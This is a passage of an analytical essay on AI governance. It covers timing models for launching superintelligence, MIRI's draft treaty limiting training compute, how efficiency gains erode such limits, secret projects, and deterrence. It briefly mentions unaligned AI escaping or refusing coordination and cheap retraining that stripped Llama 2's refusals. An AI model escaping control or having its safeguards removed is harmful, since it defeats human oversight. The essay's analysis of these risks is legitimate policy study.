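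Suppose that coordination would take 50 years on average, that the next hazard would arrive in 10 years on average, and that each one's chance of arriving stays the same from year to year. The chance that coordination comes first is (1/50)/(1/50 + 1/10), or one in six. If AI makes both ten times as fast, they take five years and one year on average, and the chance is still one in six. Christiano's estimate therefore needs some further reason to expect coordination to come first. Carlsmith's essay on restraint gives a reason to expect the opposite, which is that restraint depends heavily on the decisions of people and institutions, so AI labour may speed it up less than it speeds up research.

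Wei Dai also argued that some hurdles would slow only aligned systems. Almost everyone, including most unaligned AI systems, has a reason to prevent a technology that would destroy the world. But an unaligned system would gain an advantage while aligned ones waited for people to decide how they could safely change, so it would have no reason to join an agreement to wait.

Another participant replied that unaligned systems might also have complicated aims and need just as long to work them out. That may be true of some systems, but the reply doesn't apply to careless human developers, who can skip working out their aims. If Wei Dai is right on either point, *P*₂ is lower than Christiano thought, which makes alignment worth less and strengthens the case for working on coordination before the next hazard.

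### How long to wait for more safety

A world that could coordinate would still have to decide when to stop and for how long. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers this from the standpoint of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them.

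In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If a launch succeeds, everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies. Launching at once increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the risk of failure. This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33%. Bostrom later stressed that the model does not show a 97% risk to be acceptable. Among other things, it leaves out the option of launching later.

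Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate *m*₀ of 2.5% a year before a launch and *m*₁ of about 0.07% after a successful one. The risk of failure starts at *p*₀ and falls continuously at a rate *r*. The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no wait at all if the result is negative. For example, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% of its current level each year, *r* is about 0.105. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is then 9.4 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for other cases:

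| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when progress is moderate, because very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow progress often makes it pointless. Under the model, the best time to launch can also come while the risk is still high. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is as soon as the risk reaches about 19%, however much higher it started.

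Other assumptions change the length of the wait but not the general pattern. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait shortens to 6.7 years. Giving extra weight to the worst-off generally shortens it further, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

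Bostrom expects safety work to go much faster once researchers have the system they need to make safe, because they could test it directly and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, AGI becomes available in five years. The risk starts at 50% today and falls by 5% a year until then, to 39%. Over the next three and a half months, approximately, it falls at a rate of 70% a year, to 27%. It then falls by a quarter over the following year, to 20%. Launching becomes optimal in the model after this pause of 1.3 years. An extra 1.3 years of work before AGI would have cut the risk only from 39% to 36%.

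This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause before deploying it fully. If developers could speed up the period before AGI at will, the best policy under the model would be to skip most of it. In the same scenario, they would launch 3.7 years earlier than would otherwise be possible.

The advice depends on a burst of progress after AGI arrives, and Bostrom chose the rates of that progress for illustration. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found and repaired serious faults within weeks of seeing their models misbehave, which gives those rates some support, but those models could not yet overpower people. The pause also has to happen once AGI exists, when somebody could steal it or it could escape.

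Bostrom also considers the case where developers don't know the starting risk but can test the system as they work on it. The tests help only if developers act on the results, so they should launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they don't, instead of fixing a date in advance. In a version of the five-year scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, tests shorten the pause.

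### Whose interests count

Bostrom leaves future generations out of these calculations. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told a critic that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom accuses the paper of promoting accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI, but it fits his models less well, because in them it is best to wait several years if the risk is high and safety work is reducing it.

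Carlsmith makes a similar calculation but gives future people a lot of weight. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's eight billion, die each year. He estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at 0.1% a year. Suppose safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than some threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

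The higher end of that range reflects the interests of people alive today. Counting only lives, preventing 60 million deaths is worth as much as removing a 0.75% chance that all eight billion people die. The lower end reflects the survival of civilisation, including everyone who might live in the future.

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% is too high. Bostrom's figure is an average over the remaining lives of people alive today, whereas Carlsmith uses the share of people who currently die in a single year. Carlsmith's figure is the better guide to a delay of a few years, because most people alive today are still far from old age.

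The choice makes a large difference. Let *b* be the yearly background risk that superintelligence would remove, and *p* the current risk from AI. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the yearly fall in the AI risk, *r* × *p*, is no larger than *b* × (1 − *p*), the background risk multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. This happens when

*p* = *b*/(*b* + *r*)

If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the rule gives these results.

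| Whose loss counts | Background risk per year | AI risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, by Bostrom's figure | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| People alive today, by Carlsmith's figure | 0.75% | 7% | 19 years |
| Civilisation, including future people | 0.1% | 1% | 38 years |

The 19-year wait is too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. The 38-year wait rests on the optimistic assumption that safety work keeps reducing the risk by 10% a year for decades. Carlsmith concludes only that delay would probably be worthwhile for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer.

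Carlsmith also warns against asking for too much safety, such as the something-like-a-formal-proof standard that some advocates of restraint want met before development continues. Once the AI risk is low and falling slowly, another year of waiting may expose civilisation to more danger from other sources than it removes. This background risk could also rise during a halt, since existing AI might help more people make biological weapons. Carlsmith sees this as a reason to pause earlier, before such abilities have spread.

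These calculations show that developers and society could disagree about when to launch even if they agreed about the danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher one. A developer who cared only about people alive today might launch at a risk of 7% or 19%, while one who cared equally about future generations would wait until it fell to 1%. More accurate tests would not settle that disagreement, so if society wants the lower figure, it has to hold developers to it.

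### Three stages at which to stop

What a halt achieves also depends on how far AI has developed by the time it begins.

| Stage | What a halt buys | What it costs | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI research is automated | Time to build institutions before progress speeds up | The longest wait for AI's benefits, with only weaker systems to study and to help with the work | MIRI, for a long halt, and Amodei, for a slowdown |
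| At roughly human-level systems | Time to study those systems and use them for alignment research | A period when people could steal or misuse very capable systems | Bostrom, for months or a few years |
| At the strongest system that people can make safe | The most help from AI and most of its benefits | A high chance of overshooting, because nobody can see exactly where the limit is | Carlsmith, with the limit applied again at every new level |

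An early halt may be the hardest to agree on. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord believes that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. People now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but closer to the threshold they could see it in what existing systems can do. He thinks an immediate deal on self-improving AI may be harder to reach.

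But waiting for the danger to become obvious could also make an agreement harder to reach. Ord points out that when progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If automated research makes progress accelerate sharply, the first laboratory to benefit could pull ahead by the equivalent of many years. It would then have much more to lose by stopping, and its rivals would have more reason to fear it. A catastrophe may also come with no warning, or none that people recognise in time.

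Bostrom worries more about stopping too early. If a pause seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. If chips and methods keep improving during the pause, AI could also advance suddenly when it ends, leaving people little time to adapt. These are good reasons not to use up political support on a short, early pause, but they are weaker reasons against a long halt or against preparing for a later one.

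### MIRI's change of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, spent many years on alignment theory but now campaigns for a halt. In 2021, Yudkowsky still told a group of researchers that the main difficulty was technical, since coordination among a few projects would not stop others from building AGI soon afterwards. When one of them suggested using public fear to slow the field, he asked what purpose the delay would serve if everyone died at the end.

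By 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares were arguing for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* describes human extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt AI development. *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to the book, mostly treats debate about whose wishes AI should follow as a distraction from preventing its spread.

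MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI:

- In a national project, the United States would race to build superintelligence before anyone else. MIRI thinks this would probably end in loss of control, and that other powers might attack the project first.
- Under light regulation, companies would continue to make most of the decisions, which would do nothing about loss of control.
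- Under a threat of sabotage, countries would deter one another from building dangerous systems. This could lead to war, and countries might still build such systems for economic reasons.
- With an "off switch", countries would first build the ability to monitor and stop AI development everywhere, and would then probably use it for a long halt. MIRI considers this the only acceptable choice.

MIRI did not become more hopeful about the technical problem. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 post reporting that Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted to use a halt in AI development to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve the problem.

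Carlsmith expects most plans to have enhanced people do the alignment research to need more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the enhancements, create the enhanced people and wait for them to do the work. Copying human minds into computers could produce faster researchers, but he thinks the technology is still quite far off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people are working directly on it. If AI did much of the research instead, a few years might be enough, but people would first have to make that AI trustworthy.

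In terms of Christiano's model, MIRI's position is that *a* is close to zero and technical work can hardly raise it. The chance of safety is then little more than *P*₁, and safety depends almost entirely on coordinating before dangerous AI arrives. Carlsmith agrees that a strong focus on a ban would make sense for someone highly confident that humanity needs one lasting several decades, but he doesn't think anyone should be that confident. If *a* is uncertain, giving up technical work means losing the cases in which a modest improvement would have been enough.

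### An extra year or two

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, asks for much less. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow development enough to gain an extra year or two. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, then that the companies coordinate their pace, and finally that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment, but no company can take the other two steps alone.

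Whether a two-year delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk from AI and how high the background risk is. Suppose the risk from AI is 10% and falls by a tenth each year. After two years it is 8.1%, a reduction of 1.9 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile by Carlsmith's figures, which put the background risk over that time between 0.2 and 1.5 points, but not by Bostrom's, which puts it at about 5 points. If safety work instead halves the risk each year, it falls by 7.5 points to 2.5%, and the delay is worthwhile by either estimate.

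Two extra years would help even more if they came when researchers could learn the most. A company could use up its lead to pause then, which Bostrom finds relatively attractive because the pause would need no new authority and would end when a rival caught up. But he puts any current lead at no more than a few months, well short of the 1.3 years in his five-year scenario.

Some people oppose any slowdown. One reader of Bostrom's paper argued that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of people by delaying medical progress. That harm is serious, but it justifies going ahead only if it outweighs the reduction in danger from another year of work. Someone who thinks AI poses almost no danger will conclude that it does. Their disagreement with people who favor a pause is mainly about how large the risk is, and evidence might change it.

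Others fear that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian countries, which might then use AI to gain permanent control. Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates have often been too reluctant to admit that this trade-off could be real. The objection is strongest against one country stopping alone. A limit that also bound its rivals could preserve the lead, although in practice it might give them time to catch up.

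### Applying the limit again

Carlsmith wants limits on AI development that work like a company's scaling policy. Developers could move to each new level only once they met a safety standard, and that standard might have to change if projects outside the agreement were catching up. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause that solves alignment, after which the race resumes as before.

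Suppose there are five more levels of AI capability, each with a 10% risk of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.9^5, or 59%. A pause that cuts the risk to 1% at one level raises that chance only to 65%, while cutting the risk to 1% at all five raises it to 95%. Technical work has to reduce the risk at each level, and coordination has to keep developers from moving to the next level before that work is done.

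Coordination and technical work have to develop together, and preparation for a halt has to begin well before the halt. MIRI thinks an off switch for AI development could take years to build, and that countries could start building it without agreeing that they will ever need to use it. Carlsmith also thinks the case for "building the brakes" is strong. Even Bostrom's brief pause might need inspectors to confirm that the largest American and Chinese data centres were idle. If governments waited until AGI arrived to negotiate those inspections, they could miss the months in which he expects a pause to help most.

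## How long an agreed limit could hold

Governments that set up inspections in time would still have to keep the limit working for years. Better methods let developers do more with the same chips, so a limit on compute weakens even if everyone obeys it. The projects that inspectors have to find also get smaller.

### The MIRI draft

One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. It would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the agreement would limit training compute instead.

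| Compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

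The ban would apply to training runs smaller than those behind many existing models. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

Any cluster of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility declared to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them while inspectors checked for banned training. Inspectors could use cameras and power readings, or repeat some of the declared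 work to see whether it matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. China's own supply chain is growing, so inspectors would need access there too.

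The draft also restricts research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, help people train it outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted.

If one country suspected another of cheating, it could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the agreement's Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection unanimously, and its initial members would be the United States and China. The draft would therefore let either country block an inspection of its own territory. Both would have to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, as the draft expects, and on whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum.

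Enforcement would normally begin with sanctions and other diplomatic pressure. As a last resort, a country could sabotage a dangerous project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, and the other parties would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters. Other countries could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

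The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they work on and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They think this could take decades, so the limit may have to hold that long even as better AI development methods make it harder to maintain.

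### How better methods wear the limit down

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. The time it takes to fall a hundredfold is

*t* = ln(100)/ln(*g*)

In the MIRI draft, the compute threshold for banned training is a hundred times the threshold below which nobody monitors training, so a hundredfold fall in the compute needed for a capability could move it from banned to unmonitored. After such a fall, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22, which the owner of 16 H100s could supply in a week without telling anyone.

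| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis of the estimate | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Models from 2012 to 2023, counting only the main stage of training | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | Many models and tests placed on a single scale | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | Models from 2023 to 2025, median across levels of capability | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | The same models, weighted average across levels | 1.1 years |

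The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put the rate at 3 to 4, one of them a guess by Amodei. The 2024 study leaves out the later training that teaches models to reason and follow instructions, where developers have recently made much of their progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, are the source of the figure of 6. They put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. They then treat a model's capability *C* as

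*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is its training compute and *b* is the quality of its methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the same capability needs e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. An error in *k* therefore has a large effect on the answer, and the main estimate of *k* comes from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama family. A more direct method in the same study gave yearly falls of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of about 10.

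The two highest figures come from a post by MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, the post measures how quickly the least compute used to reach that level fell over time. As a check, it compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, did better with about a tenth of the compute, which is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year.

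These results range from a factor of about 2 a year at one level of capability to 30,000 at another. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the Rosetta Stone study, took this as a sign that the method is unreliable. He added that developers increasingly train models to do well on tests, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more when they answer. But he agreed that a factor of 3 a year is too low for how fast others catch up with a known capability. Asked about one such level, he forecast about a 13-fold fall in the following year, while the post's author forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

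Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds published estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 1.1 and 300 a year. Its best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At a factor of 10, the compute needed falls a hundredfold in two years. The same fall takes 6.6 years at a factor of 2 and 14 months at a factor of 50. A fixed limit on training compute would therefore probably lose most of its effect well before a decades-long research programme finished.

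A limit might also slow the efficiency gains that erode it, because developers who could not train larger models would miss the gains that depend on scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most efficiency gains over the past decade came from methods that help more at larger scales. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small experiments at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also reports that some improvements help little at small scales, or even do harm.

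MIT FutureTech estimates that efficiency at a scale of 10^23 FLOP improved only 2.23-fold a year, so the compute needed for a given capability would take 5.7 years to fall a hundredfold. That figure extrapolates from experiments at least 100,000 times smaller, and it leaves out improvements in data. Better data may explain much of the recent progress, and a limit on compute would not stop people from collecting it. Small models also improve through distillation, which trains them on the answers of larger models. An early example kept 97% of a model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Under a limit, nobody would train stronger models to learn from, but the existing ones would still be available.

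### Who gains from greater efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. Under the access effect, more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, everyone gets better performance for the same money, including the largest companies. Those companies therefore tend to find dangerous capabilities first, and others follow as costs fall.

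In an open race, the leaders' head start gives society some time to prepare. The leaders can study a new danger and use their stronger models to build defences before smaller groups catch up. Pilz and colleagues point out that the leaders lose this advantage when performance approaches a ceiling. A compute limit would have a similar effect, because smaller groups could keep approaching the limit while the leaders could not go past it. A limit would delay new dangers, but the leaders might have less of a head start when those dangers appeared.

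Both effects weaken the limit, because the access effect makes an illegal project cheaper and easier to hide, and the performance effect makes legal training more powerful each year. Cheaper hardware weakens it further. The computing power per dollar of machine learning chips has doubled about every two years, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts chip research.

Some capabilities spread without any new training. Once a company releases an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, it cannot take the copies back. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months, which roughly indicates how soon such a release can follow the frontier. The MIRI draft would not recall these models, only limit how much people can train them further. But the retraining that removed Llama 2's refusals cost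 a few hundred dollars, far less than 10^23 FLOP would cost. The limit could therefore stop someone from making an old model much stronger, but not from removing its safeguards.

### Tighter limits or less research

To keep the most capable legal AI system at the same level, the parties would have to lower the limit as fast as methods improved. If methods improved threefold each year, the largest cluster exempt from inspection would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think might be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

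Each reduction could also lead to a dispute. The head of the agreement's technical body could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but after 30 days both the United States and China would have to approve the change. Either could refuse if it thought the new limit would hurt its own companies more than the other's.

The alternative is to slow the improvement, so the draft restricts research. Even an imperfect restriction could add many years. If it cut progress from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, a hundredfold improvement would take 11 years instead of 4.2. It would take 25 years if progress fell to 1.2-fold a year. Most researchers want legal jobs, funding and publications, so a ban could slow the field a great deal without stopping everyone.

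Research is much harder to verify than chips. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and contains equipment from a few known suppliers. A few people can begin developing a new training method on ordinary computers and can copy it in seconds. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and nobody could monitor them all.

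A single discovery can also greatly reduce the compute needed. The transformer cut it by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at a rate of 3 times a year. Another discovery of that size could come with little warning, and a method unlike today's might need far fewer chips from the start.

The line between permitted and forbidden research is also unclear. A more efficient way to train a drug-discovery model might work equally well for a general system. Inspectors can count chips, but to police research they would have to judge the ideas.

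AI systems that do research create another gap. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. OpenAI estimates that its agents now complete almost half of its shorter research tasks unaided. Inspectors would now have to know what the models were working on as well as whether anyone was training a new one. Such inspections would be more intrusive and would put more corporate and military secrets at risk.

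### Secret projects

How much a secret project could achieve depends on how many chips it could hide. The table uses the MIRI draft's assumptions about the speed of an H100 and supposes that the chips work together without further losses.

| Hidden H100s | How easily others could find them | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Probably with difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |
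| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easily | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |

A cheat with 100 chips could break the limit of 10^24 FLOP within months. That would not necessarily be dangerous, because the limit is deliberately well below the level that Scher and colleagues expected to be dangerous with 2025 methods. If a dangerous system took 10^26 FLOP, building it within a few months would require about 10,000 chips, which intelligence services could probably find.

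But after a hundredfold improvement in methods, the same system would take only 10^24 FLOP to train, and 100 hidden chips could do it in four months. The safety margin is largest on the day the agreement begins. A later start would mean a smaller margin, because methods would have improved and more chips would be in unknown places.

Defectors would also need skilled staff who kept quiet, and an engineer afraid of superintelligence might report the project. A large data centre could take months to build. But a government could help hide the work inside a military site, where few outside inspectors would get in. Special security features in chips might eventually let others check remotely how the chips are used, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop. Until then, people would have to inspect the chips on site.

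### States that stay out

An agreement that covered only the leading countries would gain limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next actor would probably reach their level within a couple of years.

The draft therefore offers members access to AI chips and denies it to outsiders. This is a strong incentive while a few companies control the supply, and a small country would struggle to build a rival chip industry in secret. The incentive is weaker for a country that already has many chips, or whose government believes superintelligence would make it invulnerable. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. To make leaving harder, Scher and colleagues suggest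 that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, though each would then have to trust the other not to use the switches first.

How long the limit holds also depends on how an outsider trains its models. A country that has to train at the old scale needs a visible data centre, but after ten years of better methods it may not. Members could keep chips from outsiders for longer than ideas, which is another reason the draft includes measures to stop publication of the most dangerous research.

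### A limit on the kind of system

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes stricter rules for AI systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence, which he argues pose the most acute risks. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a limited personal assistant can be autonomous and general but weak. He considers a very capable system that only answers questions less dangerous because it cannot do much on its own.

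Aguirre would make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. In some cases, executives could also face criminal charges. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system lacked one of the properties or was otherwise controllable. Aguirre would then add licences and safety standards, because he doubts that liability alone can prevent large-scale disasters.

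Better methods would not weaken this rule in the same way, because it would cover a general, highly capable agent whether training took 10^27 FLOP or 10^22. Companies could also keep earning money from other kinds of AI, which would reduce the pressure to break the rule.

A limit on autonomy would be harder to verify than a limit on compute, because inspectors can measure compute but have to judge autonomy. A developer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by adding a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer. The model's files stay the same, so an inspector who examined only the model might miss the change. Inspectors would also have to judge generality and intelligence, which, like autonomy, are matters of degree.

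Aguirre therefore adds caps on compute as a backstop. He would start by limiting the total compute behind any output to 10^27 FLOP and the speed of a running system to 10^20 operations a second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. His cap on training is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that only four of the eight proposals it compares set thresholds, with bans starting anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If methods become 3 times more efficient each year, that range equals about six years of progress. Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain and perhaps less relevant, but thinks the time they gain would be valuable.

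### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries could also try to hold a limit without a full agreement, by threatening to sabotage any rival that came close to superintelligence. Suppose a successful project would be worth *G* to the country that built it, sabotage would cost that country *L*, and the chance that a rival would find and stop the project in time is *s*. Racing is a bad bet if

*s* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

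To deter the project, the chance of sabotage has to be above 50% if the gain and loss are equal, and above 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance would therefore be hard to deter, unless it also feared losing control of the system.

Better methods would weaken this approach too, because sabotage works best against large, visible data centres and *s* falls as projects shrink. Sabotage may also only delay a project. A cyberattack reportedly carried out by the United States and Israel destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but both countries still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Destroying an AI data centre would leave the researchers' knowledge intact, along with any copies of the model stored elsewhere.

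The threat is also dangerous when one nuclear power makes it against another. Governments would have to decide how far a rival's AI development could go before they attacked, often from incomplete intelligence. If false alarms had a 2% chance each year of causing an attack, the chance of at least one such attack in 20 years would be 33%. To reduce this danger, the MIRI draft would require an attacker to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the parties would agree in advance that such an attack was not an act of aggression. This might help against a small state or a private group, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting the bombing of its own data centres, even if it had signed the agreement.

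### Concentrated power

Any body strong enough to enforce a global limit might abuse its power. Christiano's example of a "singleton-lite", a single agency in charge of advanced chips, set off an argument about this in 2016. He compared it to a world in which one body had sole access to technology invented after 1950. One critic said that destruction by AI would be preferable, and that even a risk of extinction could not justify denying people basic liberties.

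Defenders of an agreed limit compared it with state control of nuclear technology, which most people do not experience as tyranny. Critics replied that this control had not stopped North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and that computers are far more useful in ordinary life than bombs. Christiano's best argument was that guarding factories and data centres takes less surveillance than letting everyone own computers powerful enough to do great harm, because somebody would then have to watch what everyone did with them.

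That argument holds only as long as dangerous AI needs large facilities. If better methods let someone train a dangerous system on a home computer, the agency would have to either let the limit fail or monitor private homes. A limit that depends on a few visible sites is easier to enforce and safer for liberty. The research restrictions help keep large facilities necessary, but they also seriously reduce the freedom of people who work on AI.

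Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. This argument is strong only to someone who expects superintelligence soon and doubts it would be shared widely.

One critic of the singleton-lite asked what would counterbalance its power. The MIRI draft provides only a partial counterbalance. The United States and China could veto each other's decisions, and their inspectors would watch each other, so neither could easily use the agreement to dominate the other. But together they could change the agreement even if every other member objected. Other countries could make recommendations and attend a review every three years, but would have no vote. A larger council would protect them better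 but would make unanimous decisions even harder to reach. An automatic end date, with a vote to renew, would make the agreement's powers easier to remove but give every member a regular chance to let the limit lapse.

### How far agreement has got

Public support for a halt has grown faster than any arrangement to enforce one. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. Scher and colleagues acknowledged at the time that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept their proposal.

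In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept outside evaluators. Then, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, and Chinese companies are not part of it.

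On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. The MIRI researchers had listed hotlines between the two governments as a step countries could take immediately. They propose starting with such measures and adding restrictions as trust grows.

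A limit would require the two governments to tell each other where their large data centres are, let foreign inspectors in and agree on a number that their own companies could not exceed. Registering chips and testing inspection methods will be easier while a dangerous project still needs thousands of chips.
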